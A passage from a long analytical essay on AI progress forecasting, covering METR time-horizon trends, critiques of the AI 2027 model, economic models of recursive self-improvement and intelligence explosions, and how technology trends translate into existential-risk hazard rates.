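The first two singular dates have passed. The third is two days after von Foerster's, a coincidence the contributor noticed. The prediction for m = 1 clearly failed, because Opus 4.5, released almost three weeks after that date, had a horizon of about five hours.

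The last column of the table is a rough test of the other dates. It extends each curve from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 to the release of Opus 4.6 six months later. Exponentials with doubling times of 197, 131 and 89 days give 7, 9 and 15 hours from the same start. METR measured 12 hours, but its confidence intervals often span a factor of two either way, so the true figure could be between 6 and 24 hours. That counts against the hyperbola with m = 2, which gives 33 hours, and the S-curve with a ceiling near 200 minutes. All three exponentials and the hyperbolas with m = 3, 4 and 5 fit within the range.

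### The shrinking doubling times of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, a small group of forecasters released *AI 2027*, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. They considered that year plausible, though none of them had it as a median forecast, and published a model to explain why. The model estimates when AI companies will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best human engineer at the leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

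One version of the model extends METR's 80% time horizon, starting from 15 minutes. It gives a 45% weight to a superexponential curve in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. This is the same geometric series that produces a singular date for a hyperbola. Infinitely many doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

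In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist and blogger titotal points out that the starting horizon doesn't appear in this sum. The curve would still reach infinity after 45 months if it started from a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes. One Reddit user ran the model from 15 nanoseconds, and its median date for a superhuman coder was still only 2035. The 10% greatly affects the date, but the forecasters gave little justification for it and treated it as certain.

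Titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable constants. They were almost indistinguishable over the 11 data points, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Even the "exponential" option in the forecasters' model was superexponential, because they added a further speed-up from AI helping with AI research. The forecasters had also shared a graph as a rough picture of their forecast and plotted new AI models on it as they came out, but the graph's curve did not come from their model.

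AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts some of these points and rejects others. The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, including a bug in the calculation of the research speed-up. Fixing it moved their median date by about nine months. Together, all the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, plus a few of the forecasters' own, moved the median for one forecaster's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

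They call a shift of this size normal for such a young subject, and say a flawed model is still better than intuition alone. They may be right, but a model whose date moves by 27 months when people check it is too imprecise to distinguish 2027 from 2030.

AI Futures Project replies to the nanosecond example that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on what AI can already do. This is a fair answer, but it means the model needs an estimate of how hard each doubling is at every level of ability, and nobody has measured that for long tasks.

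They admit that the data are weak evidence for the superexponential curve, and defend it mainly with a theoretical argument. Suppose AI eventually becomes better than people at coding tasks of every length. Its success rate might then stay above 80% however long the task is, which would make its 80% horizon infinite by METR's definition. An exponential curve can't reach infinity in finite time. METR made the same argument in its original paper.

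The horizon could be infinite without anything physical being infinite, and the same is true of Ord's mean time between failures. But the argument doesn't show when the curve starts to bend. The horizon could grow exponentially until shortly before such an AI system arrives. AI Futures Project accepts that this could happen but expects the curve to bend earlier.

Their second reason is that long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require a lot of new specialised knowledge, but going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires getting better at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, which are skills AI can use everywhere. Titotal doubts that this argument applies to today's AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer examples of year-long projects than of week-long ones.

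One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, tried to quantify his intuitions about how much easier each doubling of task length is than the one before. He got about 7% by comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and about 30% by comparing weeks with years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is shorter by the same percentage, task length would become infinite after 64 months at 7% and after 15 months at 30%. Lifland doesn't consider these intuitions strong evidence.

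So far, the measurements fit the forecast but don't favour its superexponential curve over a plain exponential. If we count from April 2025 and leave out the research speed-up, the superexponential curve gives an 80% horizon of 78 minutes for February 2026. A plain exponential with a doubling time of 4.5 months gives 70. METR measured a little over an hour for Opus 4.6 and found that other reasonable methods could raise that figure by up to 100%, so the eight-minute gap between the forecasts is far too small to detect.

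### Equal multiples are not equal steps

All these forecasts assume that a doubling of the horizon means about the same thing anywhere on the scale, or that its meaning changes smoothly. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, checked this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used which models solved each task to estimate its difficulty for AI, then compared that difficulty with the time the task takes a person.

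METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve instead and found it nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

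They tested the bent line by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and it did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same success curves.

Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential trend, but they also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart can therefore be read as showing ability that rises by a similar amount each year, as the Elo ratings of chess programs have, with the exponential coming from the conversion into human time.

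This matters most for tasks longer than any in the suite. Suppose that ability keeps rising at a steady rate. If difficulty hardly increases between week-long and year-long tasks, the horizon will rise quickly from a week to a year and look as if it will become infinite at a finite date. If difficulty rises steeply after a week, the horizon will look as if it has reached a ceiling. AI Futures Project's claim about planning skills is in effect a prediction of the first case, and titotal's doubt about training examples is in effect a prediction of the second. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason for the line to keep its present shape for longer tasks.

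### Why the suite can't settle it

METR's suite contains no task longer than 30 hours. In January, it had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR estimated the length of the rest, and it calculates that about a fifth of its estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than they appear, because an overestimate can put a task among the longest.

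The results for the strongest models therefore depend heavily on details. METR tested several reasonable changes to the calculation for Opus 4.6:

| Change | Effect on its 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only private tasks | down 40% |
| Use other plausible success curves | down by up to 35% |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | down about 30%, very uncertain |
| Cap every task at 8 hours | down 10–15% |

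Failures on short tasks can raise a model's estimated horizon. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task of under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12. METR's formula predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. *How to game the METR plot* describes a similar oddity in the estimate for an earlier model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task between two and four hours.

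Above 16 hours, the problem is worse. In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it also added a warning that measurements above that length are unreliable with its current tasks. A calculation shows why. The 50% and 80% horizons of Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. With that β, a model's success rate on a 24-hour task would be:

| True 50% horizon | Success rate on a 24-hour task |
|---|---|
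| 30 hours | 53% |
| 60 hours | 63% |
| 120 hours | 72% |

Doubling the horizon raises the success rate by only about ten percentage points. With ten tasks of that length, chance alone would typically move the rate by about 15 points. Running the same ten tasks repeatedly would hardly reduce this variation, because most of it comes from which tasks are in the suite.

Suppose the horizon stops growing at 60 hours. The next model would score about 63% on such tasks, compared with 72% if the horizon had doubled again, and METR couldn't reliably tell the difference. A plateau at that level could go unnoticed for several doubling periods.

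A singularity would be just as hard to detect. An AI system with an infinite horizon would succeed more than half the time on tasks of every length. But no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so a system with a 120-hour horizon would also succeed more than half the time on all of them. METR's formula adds to the difficulty because, for any β above zero, the predicted success rate falls to 50% at some length. The calculation would therefore give a finite horizon unless success stopped falling with length altogether, and that horizon would depend mostly on how the model did on much shorter tasks.

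Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to time people doing them. If the horizon keeps doubling every 129 days, as it has recently, it will grow from 16 hours to a working month in a little over 14 months. METR would then have to pay several skilled people to spend about a month each on every task, and many of them might fail.

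## Whether a feedback exists that could sustain the acceleration

The curves fitted to METR's data match it about equally well but give different forecasts, and new measurements will distinguish between them only slowly. A forecaster who knows what drives a trend can judge sooner whether it will continue by measuring that cause too. For example, anyone watching birth rates could see Kremer's population feedback breaking down decades before the 2026 date.

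For technology in general, the usual candidate is the loop Good described, in which machines design better machines. This loop would supply the cause missing from the second step of the 2009 argument. But it would speed up progress only if each improvement helped with the next one by more than the next one had become harder.

### The research loop and its threshold

Economists mostly start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that A doubles when a system of given ability takes half as much computing power to train. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2, A rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Let R stand for research effort. In a simplified version of the model,

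growth rate of A = c·R/A^β

where c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, the same effort buys the same percentage improvement for ever. If β is 1, software that is twice as efficient takes twice as much effort to improve by another one per cent.

Suppose humans do the research and a company doubles the number of researchers. Progress is twice as fast at first, then slows as the remaining ideas get harder to find. It returns to its old rate once A^β has doubled, which takes 1/β doublings of A. So 1/β is the return to research, the number of doublings of A that each doubling of effort produces.

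Now suppose that AI does the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run roughly twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A:

growth rate of A = c·A^(1−β)

This is again the equation for hyperbolic growth, with k = 1 − β. Growth speeds up only if β is below 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of A.

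Take a return of 2. Each doubling of A makes further progress about 1.41 times as hard, but also doubles the research effort, so the next doubling comes 1.41 times as fast. With a return of ½, each doubling of A makes progress four times as hard and still only doubles the effort, so the next doubling takes twice as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months:

| Return to research | First five doublings (months) | What follows |
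|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | infinite after 41 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | exponential growth |
| ½ | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | growth in a straight line |

In the last row, there is no explosion even though AI does all the research and every system helps to build a better one. Even in the first row, the value is infinite only in the formula, because training runs and experiments set a minimum for what *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the generation time.

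*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) assumes that the feedback exists. It uses processor speed as a crude measure of machine intelligence and assumes that this speed doubles every 18 months. Humans start 100 times ahead, so machines catch up after about 10 years and take over the engineering. Machine intelligence then grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity 2.16 years later, about 12 years after the start. The basic version has no term for ideas getting harder to find, which amounts to setting β at zero. The time from takeover to infinity rises to 4.3 years with β at 0.5 and almost 22 years with β at 0.9, and if β is 1 or more, machine intelligence never reaches infinity.

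Kendiukhov also considers other exponents and admits that the present trend can't show which is right. While humans do the engineering, the engineer's intelligence is constant, so any rule linking it to the speed of progress fits the same exponential. The rules' predictions differ only once the engineer's intelligence starts to increase.

### Fixed chips and human steps

So far we have assumed that everything research needs grows along with A. In practice, AI researchers also need to run experiments, which require chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

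Suppose AI labour and chips for experiments contribute equally to research effort. If the number of chips is fixed, each doubling of A multiplies effort by only 1.41 instead of 2. With a return of 2, the extra effort exactly cancels the extra difficulty, and the explosion in the table becomes exponential growth. If AI labour contributes only a third, the growth rate falls over time.

Human steps can be a harder limit. Suppose people must still approve designs or judge which results matter, and this work takes 10% of a project's time today and never gets faster. Then a project can't go more than ten times as fast, however many AI researchers the company runs. With a return of 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the next doublings take roughly 9.3, 7.8, 7.2, 7.5, 8.7 and 10.9 months, and the eighth takes longer than the first.

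The first few doublings in this case look much like the start of an explosion, and nobody could reliably distinguish the two on METR's chart. Someone who knew that human work still took up a tenth of each project, and that nobody was trying to reduce it, would expect the acceleration to fade.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar "growth spurt" that comes from the software itself. AI may be good at speeding up only some parts of training. If one of those parts runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency, and after that the parts AI can't improve limit how fast training can go.

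In the extreme version of their most pessimistic example, the computing power a company can train with limits how far better algorithms can raise capability, so capability stops rising when the company stops getting more chips. There is some evidence for a milder version. One study they cite estimated that training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. But companies may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips, so the pattern doesn't prove that progress would stop without them.

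The number of chips isn't fixed either, because more capable AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. This second loop loosens the limit, but more slowly than software can improve, because it requires building factories and power stations.

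### Ideas do get harder to find

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with results in several industries. Their most famous case is Moore's law. The density of chips kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine.

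The 18-fold rise in research effort, which sceptics about an intelligence explosion often cite, doesn't show that the return to research is below 1. The rise is about 4.2 doublings of effort, and chip density doubled about 21 times over the same four decades or so. That gives a return of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. The figure does rule out one kind of acceleration, in which a fixed number of human researchers makes discoveries faster and faster because knowledge makes further discovery easier.

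If chips could do all the research on chips, with nothing else needed, Bloom's numbers would imply an explosion. But chip research needs a great deal else, including factories that cost billions and take years to build. The estimated return for the whole US economy is only about a third, too low to imply an explosion. The return varies enormously between fields, and AI software has a much shorter record than either chips or the US economy.

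### Chalmers and Thorstad

Philosophers had argued about the same quantity in less numerical terms. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), turned Good's paragraph into an explicit argument. Suppose humans build a machine 10% more intelligent than they are. If a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines, this machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself. After enough repetitions, the machines are as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice.

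The argument depends on the word "proportionate". Chalmers defends it by pointing out that small differences in ability can have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who by most measures wasn't vastly more intelligent than an average person but helped to invent the computer. Chalmers takes seriously the possible obstacles that returns will diminish or that people or machines will decide not to build the next system.

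David Thorstad replies in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that this is very little support for a claim about growth over many rounds. What happened around Turing shows at most that returns were high when computing had barely begun. Thorstad also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. He cites Bloom's results on ideas getting harder to find, argues that research can get stuck on whichever part improves least, and points to physical limits on hardware. He adds that in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting, exponentially more computing power has brought roughly steady gains.

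Bottlenecks are the most serious of these problems for Chalmers, because one slow step is enough to stop the acceleration even when the return to everything else is high. Physical limits may be too distant to matter this century. The chess argument depends on the units, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Bloom's results allow a return above or below 1, as the example of chips shows.

Thorstad is also right that the burden of proof is on whoever predicts an explosion. He gives reasons to doubt that the return stays above 1, but no measurement showing that it is below 1. Chalmers's premise likewise lacks a measurement showing that the return is above 1. Even if the premise holds, a steady 10% improvement per round gives only exponential growth unless the rounds get shorter.

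### Nordhaus's tests on the economy

Another approach is to look for the feedback's effects in economic statistics, as the economist William Nordhaus did in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017). He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year.

In Nordhaus's model, the key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If it is below 1, cheap computing soon stops mattering, because production still needs workers and materials. If it is above 1, computers and software take over more and more of production and help to produce more computers and software, so growth accelerates. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and computing that improved by 10% a year, growth rose beyond the range of the chart after about 70 years.

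He then checked six signs of such a process in US data.

| What to look for | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Productivity growth speeding up | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital earning a rising share of income | Yes: up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio had slowly fallen |
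| Computers, software and similar assets becoming a larger share of capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Hidden productivity growth, visible in industries that use IT | No |

That makes two weakly positive results, three negative and one ambiguous. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* counts four failures and puts the best estimate of the elasticity below 1, while Nordhaus says in his revised paper that the data can't distinguish it from 1. He also looked at 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929. People did not shift their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest, so rapid progress in those goods had little effect on overall growth.

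Nordhaus extended the trends in the two positive tests and put the singularity about a century away or more. In his simulation, rapid growth becomes obvious once capital earns about 80% of income, and capital's share would reach that level in about 2100 if its recent trend continued. But this is a straight-line forecast of a process that is supposed to accelerate, so the date is too late if the model is right.

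The data in the 2017 version end between 2012 and 2015, before large language models existed. Nordhaus published the paper in a journal in 2021, before the current wave of spending on AI. The tests on productivity and information capital would be the most interesting to repeat with data from 2025 and 2026.

Newer data might still not show a feedback loop in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad abilities that raise economic output. AI could become very good at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, while remaining mediocre at most other work. AI research would then accelerate, but Nordhaus's tests would still show nothing unusual.

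### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback loop directly. In September 2026 they concluded that it is "not currently strong enough" for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, though it seems to be getting stronger.

Their estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They combine three numbers:

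- **The return to research.** AI software became about three times as efficient each year, while research inputs also roughly tripled. The return is therefore about 1.
- **The effect of software on capability.** Each doubling of A adds about 4.5 ECI points.
- **The effect of capability on research.** Almost nobody has measured this, so they work out how large it would have to be.

With a return of 1, research effort must double each time A doubles. That doubling is spread over 4.5 points, so each point requires about 15% more research. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

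The estimate of the actual effect starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The gain over those 16 points would have to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

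The 9% estimate is probably too high for that period. Cunningham and colleagues doubt the fourfold estimate, and when research also needs experiments, it doesn't speed up as much as the staff do. The 9% estimate also combines a survey about one model with another model's score. However, it is an average, so if nearly all the gain came in the last eight points, the recent effect would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

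The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast AI software improves, and the result depends heavily on which one is used. The table keeps their other numbers the same.

| Improvement in software per year | Return to research | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
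| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, even an average gain of 9% is enough. The 10-fold estimate covers all of AI software, while the first three cover only the initial stage of training, so the rows don't measure exactly the same thing. But the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on the choice of estimate.

In a July research note for METR (2026) about an earlier version, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A better estimate would need figures that only the AI companies have, such as how much of their research budgets they spend on running AI researchers.

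### What the AI companies report

The companies do publish some figures. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports Anthropic's estimate that AI carried out 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic made the measurement itself and used its own models to rate the work.

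The jump from 1% to 26% is in AI's share of the work, not in the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure may be higher, because AI also helps people with the rest. Still, unsurprisingly, Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained twofold speed-up. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over at least 90% of the work.

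Spending has risen even faster. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily use of AI grew from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. The researchers presumably find AI useful, but these figures measure the resources used in research, not the results.

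AI working on its own has produced less impressive results. METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and each one per cent gain took people roughly 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computing each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions.

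*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots in an orchard that pick only the low-hanging fruit. An agent can then contribute a lot when it first arrives and much less afterwards, so the early gains from each new model would be a poor guide to how long the acceleration will last. Better models may find improvements that current ones can't, though, so the small gains in METR's test don't set a permanent limit.

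### The warning of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, two weeks after the date on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, more than 20 researchers published a warning that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

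Their main argument is that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who work on the most advanced AI systems, because a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow. They think the resulting feedback could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they accept that an intelligence explosion is uncertain, and that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent it.

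Having a thousand times as many researchers may speed up research by much less than a thousandfold. If AI labour and a fixed stock of chips contribute equally, research effort rises about 32-fold. If a tenth of each project has to wait for people, the speed-up is less than tenfold. Either would be dramatic. For comparison, a 12-fold speed-up would fit a year's progress into a month. But how long the speed-up lasted would still depend on the return to research.

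The two papers are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback loop while people still do most of the research, and the warning is about what happens once they don't. According to Stan, the warning cites tentative extrapolations under which AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. That date comes from extending trends, so it isn't evidence that feedback will keep them going.

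Forecasts made a year earlier were more cautious. In a METR study of August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20% that effective computing power, which combines chips and better software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Much of the evidence that AI helps with research is newer than those estimates.

More evidence may not bring agreement. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that experts disagree about whether automated research will make progress accelerate or level off. They start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they interpret the same data differently. Someone who thinks human judgement is the bottleneck can accept all of Anthropic's figures and still expect a plateau. To change that person's mind, a company would have to show that research keeps speeding up after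 people stop making the important decisions.

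## From technology trends to a rate of existential risk

Even if research keeps accelerating, the 2009 argument still depends on faster technological progress making risk grow faster, and it has less data for this step than for any earlier one. *An Existential Risk Singularity?* offers as evidence a count of risks that rises roughly twelvefold between 1945 and 2045, and three probabilities from different periods.

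### The count of 23 risks

The count comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, which has 23 numbered entries in four groups: sudden extinction, permanent stagnation, a future far narrower than it could have been, and a slow loss of everything we value. A twelvefold rise to 23 implies that the post started from about two risks before 1945.

Bostrom meant the list as a basis for discussion, and its headings aren't consistent units for counting risks. Nanotechnology has two entries, one for deliberate misuse and one for accidents. Superintelligence and world government also appear twice each. Four others are catch-alls called "something unforeseen". Merging the pairs and dropping the catch-alls reduces the 23 risks to 16, and then splitting the entry on physics disasters into its three scenarios brings the total to 18.

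The starting number is just as flexible. The list includes four risks that existed before 1945: asteroids, natural disease, hostile aliens, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. Counting four old risks instead of two makes the rise less than sixfold. Bostrom also left out some natural dangers that he thought too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster, including supervolcanoes, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. Adding back the six that come from space or from volcanoes gives 10 risks before 1945 and 29 afterwards, a threefold rise.

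Many of the 23 entries also depend on technologies that nobody had built in 2002 and nobody has built since, such as self-replicating nanobots and uploaded minds. The post includes them because futurists expected many of these risks to arise within three decades. So the 2045 end of the curve is a forecast and can't be used as evidence that the forecast is right.

A longer list may also mean only that people have noticed more dangers. Asteroids threatened people in 1800 as much as they do today, but few people then would have listed them. A list can also include dangers that never existed. Bostrom counts the first atomic test as the first man-made existential risk because some people at the time feared that it would ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know was impossible. Counting it is reasonable, since people have to act on what they know at the time. But this kind of count changes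 whenever people think of a possible danger or rule one out, even if the actual danger stays the same. It would probably have risen after 2002 even if technology had stood still, because more people were studying the subject.

Even a perfect count of risks would not measure how large each one is. Twenty dangers that each have a one-in-a-million chance per year add up to about 0.002% a year, while a single danger with a 0.1% annual chance adds 50 times as much risk. Some dangers may also have no clear boundaries, which would make them impossible to count. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that many AI-related harms could slowly weaken economies and political institutions until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

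### Three probabilities and a common scale

The post gives three probabilities, which it describes as "not entirely commensurate". The first is the chance per century of a comet or asteroid impact, which the post calls extremely low. The second is President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". The third is a range of estimates of the chance that humanity will destroy itself within the next century, from Bostrom's 25% to the astronomer Martin Rees's 50%.

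These are probabilities of different events. Kennedy was talking about a war, which humanity might have survived, and Rees about whether our present civilisation would last until 2100. Bostrom's paper gives no end date for its 25%, which covers all four of his groups, including futures in which people survive. He also meant it as a minimum and thought the best estimate might be considerably higher.

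They also cover very different lengths of time, and the usual way to compare such figures is to convert them into a hazard rate, the probability per year of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time. If the total over some period is H, the probability of a catastrophe in that period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year, the cumulative hazard H is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is about 11%, slightly less than 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once.

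A probability can't grow exponentially for long because it can't exceed 1, but a hazard rate has no upper limit because it measures risk per unit of time. A hazard of 12 a year means an average wait of one month for the catastrophe. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days, so Kennedy's estimate of the odds corresponds to a hazard of about 11 to 19 a year during the crisis. A 25% risk spread evenly over a century is a hazard of only about 0.3% a year.

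The post's three figures don't form a rising curve on this scale, because they peak in October 1962. Even if only one nuclear war in a hundred would have been an existential catastrophe, the hazard during the crisis was about 40 times the level implied by Bostrom's 25%. The post allows that the Cold War may be an exception to its curve.

The first and third figures support the claim that most existential risk now comes from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate, based partly on how long other mammal species survive, that the chance of natural disasters causing human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. A hazard of 0.3% a year would be about 2,500 times higher. But the higher figure is a subjective estimate, and two hazard rates aren't enough to tell whether the hazard rose exponentially, in a straight line or in a single jump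 when nuclear weapons arrived.

### What a doubling hazard would do

Suppose the hazard is 0.01% a year today and doubles every 10 years. Adding it up over T years gives

H = 0.0001 × (10/ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1)

After 50 years, H is about 0.045 and the probability of a catastrophe is about 4%. After 100 years, H is about 1.48 and the probability is 77%. The table compares this path with others that start from the same hazard.

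| Path of the hazard | Risk over 50 years | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.01% a year | 0.5% | 1% |
| Rises by 0.01 points every 10 years | 1.7% | 6% |
| Doubles every 10 years until year 50, then halves every 10 years | 4% | 9% |
| Doubles every 10 years until year 50, then stays level | 4% | 18.5% |
| Doubles every 10 years throughout | 4% | 77% |

The last three paths are identical for 50 years. People could not tell from those years which path they were on, and they would have a 96% chance of getting through them without a catastrophe. The forecast also depends heavily on the doubling time. If the hazard keeps doubling every 12 years instead of every 10, the risk over a century falls from 77% to 43%. If it doubles every 8 years, the risk is more than 99%.

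The second row shows that exponential technology doesn't have to produce an exponential hazard. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a formula in which the hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the hazard. In another of its formulas, the hazard rises towards a fixed upper limit. The paper treats these as cautious alternatives to formulas in which the hazard rises as a power of consumption. So someone certain that technology will double every 10 years, and that more technology means more danger, could still expect a risk of 6% or of 77% over the century.

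### Theories that link technology to the hazard

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Physicists in the 1930s had no way to know that setting one off would be much harder than that.

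His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law
- the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems
- people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves

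Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis also covers events less severe than an existential catastrophe, since "devastation" includes the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

The hypothesis gives no rate or date. If each invention has the same small chance, p, of being a black ball, then the hazard is p times the number of inventions per year, and it rises exponentially if that number does. This is close to what the 2009 argument requires. But the probability of having drawn a black ball after n inventions is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which depends only on n. Faster invention therefore brings the catastrophe forward without making it more likely over the whole series of inventions. Also, p may not stay constant, because some inventions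 protect people against earlier ones.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this kind of danger transition risk, because it comes from developing something new. They contrast it with state risk, which comes from existing technology and accumulates for as long as people live with it. Nuclear arsenals are mostly a state risk, because they could destroy cities this year even if nobody invents anything.

For state risk, faster technology can be safer. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard at that level. If technology advances at speed v, it spends a time dA/v on each small step dA, so the total hazard is

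H = ∫ δ(A)/v dA

The total risk depends on the hazard divided by the speed of technological progress, so moving faster through a dangerous stretch of technology lowers the risk if the annual hazard stays the same. At a hazard of 0.2% a year, crossing that stretch in 100 years carries an 18% risk, and crossing it in 50 years carries about 10%. Acceleration improves the chance of long-run survival if the hazard eventually falls fast enough towards zero. If it never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, and slowing down can only delay it.

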